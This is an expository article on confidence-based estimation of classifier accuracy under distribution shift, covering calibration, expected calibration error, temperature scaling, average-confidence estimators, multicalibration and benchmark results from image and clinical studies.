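# Estimating a Classifier's Accuracy on Shifted Data from Its Own Confidence

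## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Confidence-based accuracy estimation predicts how often a classifier will be right on new, unlabeled data. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as images or texts into a fixed set of classes, and most modern ones also output a probability for every class. Confidence-based estimators compute the predicted accuracy from those probabilities.

Medical imaging shows why such estimates are needed. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and tested it on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.802 on new Mount Sinai images but 0.717 on the NIH images. (AUC is the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random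 one without it; guessing gives 0.5.) The team could measure the drop because it had labels for both hospitals. A hospital that adopts such a network usually has no labels, since labeling takes radiologists' time, which is expensive and often unavailable, as Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) point out in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*. Brain scans present a similar problem. Magnetic resonance images typically have no fixed measurement scale, so when a local hospital uses a different scanning protocol, its staff often cannot tell whether a model still works, according to Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*.

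The task, then, starts from a trained classifier that stays as it is. Its users hold a validation set: labeled examples from the source distribution (the one that supplied the training data) which played no part in training. They also hold unlabeled inputs from the target distribution, the one the classifier now has to handle. From these they must produce one number, an estimate of the target accuracy

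$$\mathrm{Acc}_T = P_{(x,y)\sim T}\big(\hat{y}(x) = y\big),$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ its true label and $\hat{y}(x)$ the class that the classifier predicts. Adapting the classifier to the target is a separate problem, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) stress in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. So is conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of candidate labels with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. Li and colleagues note that such sets do not directly reflect how well the underlying model performs.

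### From logits to confidence

For each input, a neural classifier first computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}.$$

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials of these logits are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts the first class because it has the largest probability, and that probability, 0.844, is the confidence of the prediction.

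Softmax guarantees only that the outputs have the form of probabilities. The formula does not tie 0.844 to how often such predictions are right, and ordinary training tends to push the number too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a plausible mechanism. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, raising its confidence on them still lowers the penalty. In one run on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which the network's probabilities for those images got worse, as measured by negative log-likelihood.

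### Calibration, and how to measure it

Collect all the predictions to which a classifier gives confidence 0.8. If 80% of them are right, and the same match holds at every other level of confidence, the classifier has full calibration:

$$P\big(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{confidence} = s\big) = s \quad \text{for every } s \in [0,1].$$

The probability is taken over a distribution of inputs, so calibration is a property of a classifier and a distribution together. The same network can be calibrated on the source but not on the target. A weaker property, calibration in the large, requires only that mean confidence equal accuracy over the whole distribution.

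A well-calibrated classifier is not necessarily useful. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) give the example of a model that outputs 0.5 for every image in a set of half dogs and half cats. The model is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish dogs from cats. They also separate calibration of the top prediction (which the formula above describes) from calibration of each class's probability. Suppose a diagnostic system gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumor and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. Calibration of the top prediction concerns only the 50%, though the patient may care more about the 10%. The top prediction's probability is enough to estimate accuracy, but estimating metrics such as precision and recall requires the other probabilities too.

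A reliability diagram makes calibration visible. To draw one, sort labeled predictions into bins by confidence and plot the accuracy in each bin against its confidence. A calibrated classifier yields points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one yields points below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. The expected calibration error (ECE) does take account of that, and it reduces the picture to one number:

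$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the number of predictions in all, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. Say 600 of 1,000 predictions fall in a bin with mean confidence 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while the other 400 have mean confidence 0.70 and 60% are right. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

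ECE figures deserve some caution. Inside a bin, overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel, so binning tends to hide part of the error. When Kumar and colleagues measured a recalibrated ImageNet network with 15 bins, its calibration error came to about 0.02, and finer bins revealed at least twice as much. (They used a root-mean-square version of the error, and found the same pattern for ECE.)

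Temperature scaling is the standard simple fix for miscalibration. It divides all logits by a positive temperature $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence drops from 0.844 to about 0.63. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same. Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that minimizes the negative log-likelihood on the validation set. Li and colleagues choose the $T$ that brings mean confidence on the validation set as close as possible to accuracy on that set, which is more directly suited to estimating accuracy from confidence.

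Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, but in tests by Guo and colleagues it reduced the ECE of a ResNet-110, a 110-layer image network, from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100. Most networks in their study had an ECE between 4% and 10% before scaling. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports results with and without scaling, because differences in overconfidence between models can mask other trends. However, Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test data come from the same distribution, and a target distribution breaks that assumption by definition.

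### Three kinds of shift

Here $p(x)$ is the frequency of an input, $p(y)$ is the frequency of a class, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of a label given the input. Distributions can differ in many ways, but researchers mostly work with three idealized kinds of difference.

Covariate shift changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y \mid x)$. For example, a fruit sorter trained mostly on daylight photographs may later receive more photographs taken under lamps. The mix of pictures changes, but the probability that any given picture shows an apple stays the same. Definitions usually also require that every target input could have occurred in the source.

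Under label shift, the class proportions $p(y)$ change while the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, more patients in a waiting room have flu in January than in June, but flu causes the same symptoms in both months.

Concept shift changes $p(y \mid x)$. For example, if subscribers once welcomed a shop's newsletter but now report it as spam, the same message has a different label. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods that estimate performance commonly assume this does not happen.

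Real shifts rarely fall into just one of these categories, and the pneumonia network probably faced all three. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. The images also differed so much that a second network, trained only to identify the hospital, got 99.95% of the NIH images right. The software that extracted labels from the Mount Sinai radiologists' reports applied the pneumonia label more liberally, even when a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so the same X-ray could have received different labels at the two sites.

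You cannot tell from unlabeled data alone which kind of shift has taken place, and the classifier's accuracy depends on which it is. Suppose X-rays are either cloudy or clear, and a classifier predicts pneumonia for every cloudy one and no pneumonia for every clear one. At the source hospital, half the patients have pneumonia. Their X-rays are cloudy 90% of the time, against 30% for the other patients, so 60% of all X-rays are cloudy and the classifier is right 80% of the time. At the target hospital, only 36% of X-rays are cloudy, which either covariate shift or label shift could produce. Under covariate shift, a patient with a cloudy X-ray still has a 75% chance of having pneumonia and a patient with a clear one still has an 87.5% chance of not having it, so accuracy is 83%. Under label shift, the 90% and 30% rates still hold, so only 10% of patients have pneumonia and accuracy is 72%.

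Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, complete knowledge of the source distribution and of the target inputs determines the target accuracy if and only if the assumed kind of shift leaves only one possible $p(y \mid x)$ on the target. Covariate shift and label shift both satisfy this condition, provided one knows which of them has occurred. No estimator can therefore work under every shift, and each confidence-based estimator relies on some assumption, stated or not, about how the classifier's confidence relates to its correctness on the target.

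### Test beds and the yardstick

Researchers test an estimator on shifted data that have labels. They hide the labels from the estimator and compare its estimate with the true accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from image classification. The usual sources are CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Test bed | Source data | What differs in the target data |
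|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital artifacts |
| ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet | New photographs from a repeat of the original collection procedure |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet | Artistic renditions of 200 of the classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet | Hand-drawn sketches |
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet | Unaltered images, collected so as to make ImageNet classifiers fail |
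| BREEDS | ImageNet classes merged into broader groups | Subclasses of those groups that were absent from training |
| WILDS | Satellite images, cell microscopy, product reviews, online comments | Later years and other regions, new laboratory batches, new reviewers, comments that mention particular demographic groups |

Corruptions are a synthetic shift made by altering existing images with a program. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, which makes 75 target sets, and also supplied four extra types. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes the extra types as a small validation set for ImageNet-C, whereas CIFAR-10-C includes all 19 types. Garg and colleagues use all 19 for both datasets,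 which is why their experiments have 95 target sets.

Natural shifts arise from the way people collect data, and they can lower accuracy substantially even when nobody intends a shift. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, down to the source website and the labeling instructions. Every model they tested still lost accuracy, between 11 and 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet images and between 3 and 15 on a new CIFAR-10 set. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 new images, chance accounts for about one point of that drop.

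The usual score for an estimator is its mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between estimated and true accuracy over $N$ target sets:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_i - \mathrm{Acc}_i\big|.$$

An estimate of 80% for a true accuracy of 74% has an error of 6 percentage points. The simplest estimator returns the source accuracy without using the target data. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, computed its error for a dozen ImageNet models. It was off by an average of 23 points under natural shifts and 33 under synthetic ones. On ImageNet-A, which they treat separately from the other natural shifts because of its adversarial design, it was off by 87.

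MAE treats an estimate that is 10 points too high the same as one that is 10 points too low, although overestimating accuracy is far more dangerous in a hospital. MAE is also an average, so an estimator can have a low MAE over 95 corruption sets and still be badly wrong on a few of them.

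## Average confidence, and how much calibration it needs

Average confidence (AC) is the simplest estimator that uses the target data at all. Run the classifier on $n$ target inputs, average the confidences, and take the result as the estimated accuracy:

$$\mathrm{AC}_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad s_i = \max_j\, p_j(x_i).$$

The method has no parameters to fit and does not need the validation set. When the target contains only some of the source classes, as ImageNet-R does, Guillory and colleagues take the largest probability among the shared classes.

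This worked example uses ten validation inputs and ten target inputs. The classifier has more than two classes, so its top probability can fall below 0.5.

| | Confidence scores | Mean | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | .99 .98 .97 .95 .93 .90 .85 .75 .60 .55 | 84.7% | 8 of 10 |
| Target | .97 .95 .90 .80 .72 .68 .65 .60 .52 .45 | 72.4% | unknown |

The AC estimate of target accuracy is 72.4%. The classifier is overconfident on the source, where its mean confidence is 4.7 points above its accuracy of 80%. We cannot tell from the target scores whether 72.4% is also too high. The estimate is 2.4 points too high if seven of the ten target predictions are right, and 7.6 points too low if eight are right.

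### From ranking predictions to estimating accuracy

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, trace AC to a baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Hendrycks and Gimpel, however, wanted to identify individual wrong predictions, which only requires that confidence is usually higher for right predictions than for wrong ones. They found that a random right prediction had more confidence than a random wrong one 97% of the time on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100.

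"A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks" reports mean confidences as a warning against trusting them. Wrong predictions had a mean confidence of 86% on MNIST, 80% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on CIFAR-100. The digit classifier's mean confidence on images of random noise was 91%, so average confidence (AC) would estimate 91% accuracy on a batch that contains no digits.

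Ranking depends on the order of the scores, while AC depends on their level. Squaring all ten source scores in the table would keep their order, and so their usefulness for spotting errors, but would lower their mean from 84.7% to 74.1%. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million British patients. The two ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the model with the AUC of 0.776 overestimated the risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated model.

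### The bias and variance of AC

Let $S$ be the confidence of a random target prediction, and let $C$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The bias of AC, its average error over repeated samples from the target, is

$$\mathbb{E}_T[\mathrm{AC}_T] - \mathrm{Acc}_T = \mathbb{E}_T[S] - P_T(C=1).$$

The right-hand side is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on the target. AC is therefore unbiased exactly when the classifier is calibrated in the large on the target. This follows from the definitions alone and doesn't help in practice, because checking the gap requires target labels.

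Full calibration on the target is a stronger condition that guarantees a zero gap. Kivimäki and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Under full calibration, $P_T(C=1 \mid S=s)$ equals $s$, so Bayes' rule gives

$$s = \frac{p_T(s \mid C=1)\,P_T(C=1)}{p_T(s)},$$

where $p_T(s)$ is the density of the scores on the target. Multiply both sides by $p_T(s)$ and integrate over all scores:

$$\int_0^1 s\,p_T(s)\,ds = P_T(C=1)\int_0^1 p_T(s \mid C=1)\,ds.$$

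The left side is the mean confidence. The integral on the right equals 1, as for any density, so $\mathbb{E}_T[S] = \mathrm{Acc}_T$. An average of $n$ scores has the same expectation as a single score, so AC is unbiased for every sample size.

The variance takes one more step. Write $\mu$ for the mean confidence. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so $S^2 \le S$ and the variance of one score is at most $\mu - \mu^2$. For $n$ independent target inputs,

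$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{AC}_T) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{n} \le \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n} \le \frac{1}{4n}.$$

The bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable can be far from its mean, AC is therefore consistent, meaning that with enough data it comes as close to the true accuracy as one likes. The standard deviation of AC is at most 5 points with 100 inputs, 2.2 points with 500 and 0.5 points with 10,000. These are worst cases, reached only if half the scores are 0 and half are 1. For the ten target scores above, the bound is 15.8 points, but their spread gives an estimated standard error of about 5.7 points.

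Under full calibration, AC is also at least as precise as a labeled sample of the same size. The fraction of right predictions among $n$ labeled inputs has a variance of exactly $\mu(1-\mu)/n$, which is the upper limit for AC. (The accuracy of a particular batch also varies by chance, and an interval around AC has to allow for that.)

The variance bound does not depend on calibration. As the sample grows, AC converges to the classifier's expected confidence, whether or not that equals its accuracy, so a million inputs to an overconfident classifier give a very precise estimate that is too high. Guillory and colleagues found that AC overestimated accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet. Each version has thousands of images, so chance explains little of the error. On natural shifts, AC still did better than regressions that predict accuracy from standard measures of distance between the source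 and target data.

Kivimäki and colleagues tested AC under ideal conditions by simulating a classifier that is calibrated by construction. They drew each confidence score at random and made the prediction correct with a probability equal to that score. They lowered the accuracy in steps from 89.7% to 83.8% by changing the mix of scores, and at each step they ran 1,000 trials with batches of 100 and of 500 predictions. AC matched the true accuracy on average at every step, whereas assuming that accuracy had not changed led to growing overestimates.

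### Calibration in the large and stronger kinds

Full calibration on the target is enough to make AC unbiased, but it isn't necessary, because overconfidence at some levels can cancel underconfidence at others. AC treats all predictions as one bin, and the gap between confidence and accuracy in a single bin can never exceed the ECE over several. The bias of AC on the target is therefore at most the target ECE, and it can be far smaller. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any set of bins, and any binary classifier whose scores vary continuously from 0 to 1, some distribution makes the binned calibration error zero while the true calibration error is at least 0.49. In the one-bin case, this means AC can be exactly right even when the scores are badly wrong almost everywhere.

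The term "calibration in the large" is now common in clinical prediction, but it appeared earlier in the psychology of forecasting. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) split the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded as 0 or 1, into components. One component is the squared gap between the mean forecast and the overall frequency of the event. Yates called the ability to keep this component small calibration-in-the-large, and used calibration-in-the-small for agreement at every forecast level, which corresponds to full calibration. Yates suggested that calibration-in-the-large may reflect only baseline knowledge, such as a banker's knowledge of the usual default rate on loans.

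Clinical researchers have used the word "calibration" in both senses. According to Stevens and Poppe (2020), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, earlier papers meant that predictions agree with outcomes on average, while more recent ones require agreement in ever finer subgroups. Van Calster and colleagues arrange the meanings in four levels:

| Clinical name | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mean calibration, or calibration in the large | The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate |
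| Weak calibration | In addition, the risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate on the whole |
| Moderate calibration | Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10 in 100 have the event, and likewise at every other level |
| Strong calibration | The predicted risk is right for every combination of patient characteristics |

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes that each level implies the ones above it in the table. For a classifier's confidence, the event is that the prediction is right, and moderate calibration is then full calibration. Strong calibration, which Van Calster and colleagues call "utopic", requires the confidence to equal the true chance of being right for every input.

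The same group explains that calibration in the large deserves attention mainly at a new site, because the average predicted risk will match the event rate on the data used to develop the model. Stevens and Poppe qualify this, noting that logistic regression guarantees the match but neural networks may not. At other hospitals the two often differ. For example, researchers developed a model of coronary artery disease on 5,677 patients in Europe and America, 31% of whom had the disease, and tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had it. The predicted risks in Innsbruck were too extreme and, overall, too high, even though the disease was more common there.

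### Why calibration on the source is not enough

Since target labels are missing, calibration on the source is all that a user can check. Suppose a classifier gives only two confidence scores, 0.9 and 0.6, and that on the source the two are equally common. Predictions with confidence 0.9 are right 80% of the time, and those with confidence 0.6 are right 70% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated in the large. Now let the mix on the target be 20% and 80%, while the accuracy at each score stays the same:

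$$\mathrm{AC}_T = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.66, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_T = 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.72.$$

When 20% of the examples score 0.9 and 80% score 0.6, AC is 66% and true accuracy is 72%, so AC is 6 points too low. With the shares reversed, AC is 84% and true accuracy is 78%, so AC is 6 points too high. The classifier is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6, and these errors canceled on the source only because the two scores were equally common there. Recalibrating each score separately, so that 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.6 becomes 0.7, gives the right answer for either mix. Temperature scaling can't do this in general because it has only one number to adjust.

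Full calibration on the source solves that problem, but AC can still be wrong when the mix of inputs at a given confidence changes. Suppose the inputs with confidence 0.8 fall into two groups, A and B, and the input alone determines the group. The classifier is right on 90% of group A and 60% of group B. On the source, A is twice as common as B, so the accuracy at this score is (2 × 0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8, which matches the confidence. On the target, B is twice as common as A, so the accuracy falls to (0.9 + 2 × 0.6)/3 = 0.7, while AC still gives 0.8. This is pure covariate shift, since the probability of each label given the input has not changed.

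No other function of the confidence scores could do better here, because the scores on the target are the same as on the source. In an extreme version of the example, the classifier gives every input a confidence equal to its source accuracy. It is fully calibrated on the source, but AC returns the source accuracy for any target, just like the estimator that ignores the target data.

Kivimäki and colleagues produced both failures in a second experiment. They generated points in a plane and gave each point one of two labels, with probabilities that depended on its distance from a circle. Points with a nearly certain label counted as easy, and the rest as hard. The team trained seven kinds of classifier on data with 20% hard points, then raised that share to 60% without changing the label probabilities at each point. They used 25,000 labeled source examples to recalibrate the scores with isotonic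 regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy. The table gives results for three of the classifiers. Calibration error is the ECE with 20 bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, and the AC error is an average over 1,000 batches of 500 predictions.

| Classifier and scores | Accuracy, 20% → 60% hard | Calibration error | Error of AC, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, raw | 80.1% → 51.8% | 21.4% → 36.6% | 2.1 → 27.2 |
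| Logistic regression, recalibrated | 80.1% → 51.8% | 0.1% → 27.2% | 1.4 → 26.8 |
| XGBoost, recalibrated | 92.0% → 87.0% | 0.4% → 0.8% | 0.9 → 1.0 |

On unshifted data, the raw scores of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, were wrong by 21 points on average, yet AC was off by only about 2 because the errors largely cancelled out. After the shift, they no longer did. Logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on the source data, but AC failed there too. Its straight boundary cannot follow a circle, and its scores did not separate easy points from hard ones. When hard points became more common, accuracy fell to little better than chance, and AC missed nearly all of the drop. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, can follow a circle, and it stayed calibrated after the shift.

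Across all seven classifiers and all degrees of shift, the error of AC with recalibrated scores correlated at 0.99 with the calibration error on the same shifted data. The two failing models account for much of that correlation. But the correlation was still 0.98 in a parallel experiment with a straight true boundary, where AC with recalibrated scores was never off by more than 2.9 points on average. Raw scores gave lower correlations, 0.92 with the circle and 0.58 with the straight boundary, as one would expect if errors sometimes cancel.

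Kivimäki and colleagues conclude that AC reduces accuracy estimation to calibration, which many people already study. That is true, but the classifier must be calibrated on the target, which is no easier than estimating its accuracy there. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that calibration also reduces to accuracy estimation, since a perfect method for predicting accuracy under shift would yield a perfect method for calibration. Roughly, this is because applying such a method to just the target inputs with a confidence of 0.8 would give the calibrated value for that score.

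### What would be enough

Under covariate shift, one formula covers all these cases. Let $w(x)$ be the density ratio, which is how many times more frequent an input is in the target than in the source. As long as every target input could also have occurred in the source, an average over the target equals an average over the source with weights $w$. The bias of AC becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_T[S - C] = \mathbb{E}_S\big[w(X)\,(S - C)\big].$$

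In the example with groups A and B, confidence minus accuracy is −0.1 for A and +0.2 for B. With source shares of two thirds and one third, these average to zero. The shift gives A a weight of ½ and B a weight of 2, and the weighted average is 0.10, the error of AC. Each kind of calibration on the source makes the bias vanish for certain weights:

| Property on the source | Shifts for which AC is sure to be unbiased |
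|---|---|
| Calibration in the large | None: the weight must be 1 everywhere |
| Full calibration | Those whose weight depends only on the confidence |
| Calibration under a chosen set of weights | Those whose weight is in the set |
| Confidence equal to the true chance of being right, for every input | All covariate shifts |

The last property holds if the softmax outputs equal the true label probabilities. Kivimäki and colleagues generated the data for the circle experiment themselves, so they could compute the classifier that uses those probabilities. Its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.1% as the share of hard points grew, while its calibration error stayed between 0.5% and 0.9%, and all of that error came from sampling. With real data, nobody knows the true probabilities or can confirm them for individual inputs with a validation set.

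Calibration under a chosen set of weights is a more realistic goal. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, studied it for a closely related task, estimating the average of an outcome such as death in a new population. They train a predictor $\tilde p$ on the source and average its predictions over unlabeled people from the target, which is what AC does with confidence. Their condition is multicalibration. For every weight function $c$ in a class $\mathcal{W}$, the predictor must satisfy

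$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_S[c(X)\,(Y - \tilde p(X))]\,\big| \le \alpha.$$

This is the weaker of two versions and is often called multiaccuracy. The stronger version also requires agreement at each level of the prediction, which isn't necessary for estimating an average. If we replace the outcome $Y$ with correctness and $\tilde p$ with confidence, the expression inside the absolute value bars is the bias of AC with its sign reversed. So if the true density ratio belongs to $\mathcal{W}$, the bias is at most $\alpha$ in absolute value.

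Kim and colleagues' theorem also covers density ratios that $\mathcal{W}$ only approximates. They compare their method with propensity-score reweighting, which estimates the density ratio for one target and uses it to weight the average of the source labels. The multicalibrated predictor's error is at most that of reweighting, plus $\alpha$, plus a term for how poorly $\mathcal{W}$ fits the true ratio. Reweighting needs a new model for each target, but the multicalibrated predictor needs only labeled source data and can then be used for any target, a property they call universal adaptability.

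One test of multicalibration used a model fitted to one American health survey to estimate the 15-year mortality rate in another. The rate was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target. Averaging an ordinary random forest's predictions over the target gave an estimate that was off by 1.1 points. Multicalibration reduced the error to 0.5 points, compared with 2.4 for the standard form of reweighting. The improvement was largest in some subgroups. Among people aged 18 to 24, whose true rate was 2.2%, the error fell from 6.0 points to 1.8. Among those over 75, however, it rose from 0.5 points to 2.2.

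The choice of weights matters a great deal. In an experiment on voter turnout, Kim and colleagues created artificial shifts of increasing strength. A predictor they multicalibrated with decision trees kept a small error when the shift followed a decision tree, but not when it followed a logistic formula. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) gives more general guarantees under weaker assumptions, but these also depend on how well the class of weights can represent the density ratio. The paper also shows that the usual algorithm, which repeatedly finds the weighting with the worst violation and corrects for it, can achieve multicalibration over a much richer class than the one it searches at each step.

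Multicalibration requires the inputs themselves or facts about them, such as a patient's age or the hospital where a scan was made, which an estimator that uses only softmax outputs does not have. Ordinary recalibration adjusts each confidence without using the input, so it cannot distinguish groups such as A and B that share a score. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on the source often lose their calibration on the target under covariate shift.

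Under concept shift, none of these conditions is enough, not even confidence that was exactly right for every source input. If the labels change while the inputs stay the same, the confidences and their average stay the same too, however much the accuracy changes. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends multicalibration to such shifts by letting the weights depend on the outcome as well as the input, so someone has to anticipate how the labels might change. Kivimäki and colleagues advise using confidence-based estimators only where concept shift is unlikely. They also recommend monitoring the inputs, because for inputs unlike anything in the source there is no density ratio to rely on and no reason to expect accurate confidence.

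## What distribution shift does to calibration

How useful AC is depends on how well calibration survives a shift. Most researchers have measured this with the ECE, which is an upper limit on the error of AC. The two are equal when a classifier is overconfident in every bin, because the absolute values in the formula then change nothing:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_T = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big) = \mathrm{AC}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_T.$$

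In that case an ECE of 18% means that AC is 18 points too high.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of calibration methods under shift. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then corrupted each test set in 16 ways at five intensities, giving 80 shifted versions of each. They also used non-image data, including 37 million examples from the advertising company Criteo, where the task is to predict whether a user clicks on an ad. They replaced each categorical value in this set with a random one at a chosen rate, to imitate how product codes and similar categories come and go.

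The simplest method in the comparison was a single network with its raw softmax scores. Temperature scaling adjusted those scores using source validation data. A deep ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout ran one network many times with random parts switched off and averaged the results. The team also tried stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. It did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but the team found it hard to get working on larger problems.

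At mild intensities all the methods had a low ECE on the image data. As the intensity grew, accuracy fell and the ECE rose for every method. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the ECE, in percent, over all shifted versions of each dataset.

| Data | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7 / 12.7 / 28.8 | 2.2 / 4.9 / 18.0 | 2.1 / 3.4 / 17.4 | 3.1 / 3.7 / 11.0 |
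| ImageNet | 5.7 / 10.2 / 16.4 | 3.1 / 7.2 / 12.9 | 1.7 / 4.3 / 10.9 | 2.2 / 3.2 / 5.3 |
| Criteo | 4.1 / 9.7 / 13.5 | 5.5 / 11.3 / 14.9 | 4.3 / 8.5 / 11.6 | 4.4 / 10.0 / 14.1 |

On images, temperature scaling still improved calibration, but it helped less as the shift got worse. On CIFAR-10 it cut the lower quartile of calibration error by about 60% and the upper quartile by less than 40%. On ImageNet the cuts were 46% and 21%. On Criteo it made calibration worse at all three quartiles.

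Ensembles held up best on images. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than ensembles at the lower quartile (2.2% against 3.1%) but a much higher one at the upper quartile (18.0% against 11.0%), so choosing between them by their ECE on mild shifts would have led to the worse choice for severe shifts. Ensembles probably did better because separately trained networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If two networks each give 0.9 to a different class, their average gives neither class more than 0.5. Size alone does not explain the gain, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium and strong shifts. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble but took five times as much computing as one. On Criteo, the ensemble's ECE was no lower than a single network's, even though the ensemble ranked and scored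 the ads better at most levels of shift.

### Newer networks

The image networks in the 2019 benchmark were ResNets, which are convolutional networks that pass small filters across the image. Two years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The newest families included MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer (ViT), which treats an image as a sequence of patches, and neither uses convolutions.

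On ImageNet-C, classification error and ECE generally still rose with corruption severity, but ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. The rise was slow enough that Minderer and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy the more serious practical problem. This case is favorable for AC because confidence falls along with accuracy, so the estimate stays close to the true accuracy.

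In the newer data, larger models were only slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on the source, and for most families this trend reversed as the shift grew. Guo and colleagues had earlier found that larger networks were worse calibrated. The amount of training data does not seem to explain the differences between families. One ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images had an ECE of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively, on ordinary ImageNet after temperature scaling.

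Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that good calibration on the source usually does not carry over to shifted data, while Minderer and colleagues (2021) found that the best-calibrated models on ImageNet were largely the best calibrated on natural shifts too. Both results can hold because the 2019 study mostly compared ways of getting probabilities from the same architecture, and the 2021 study compared architectures. Source calibration is some guide to which network to choose, but lowering a given network's source ECE afterwards gives much less assurance of good calibration on the target.

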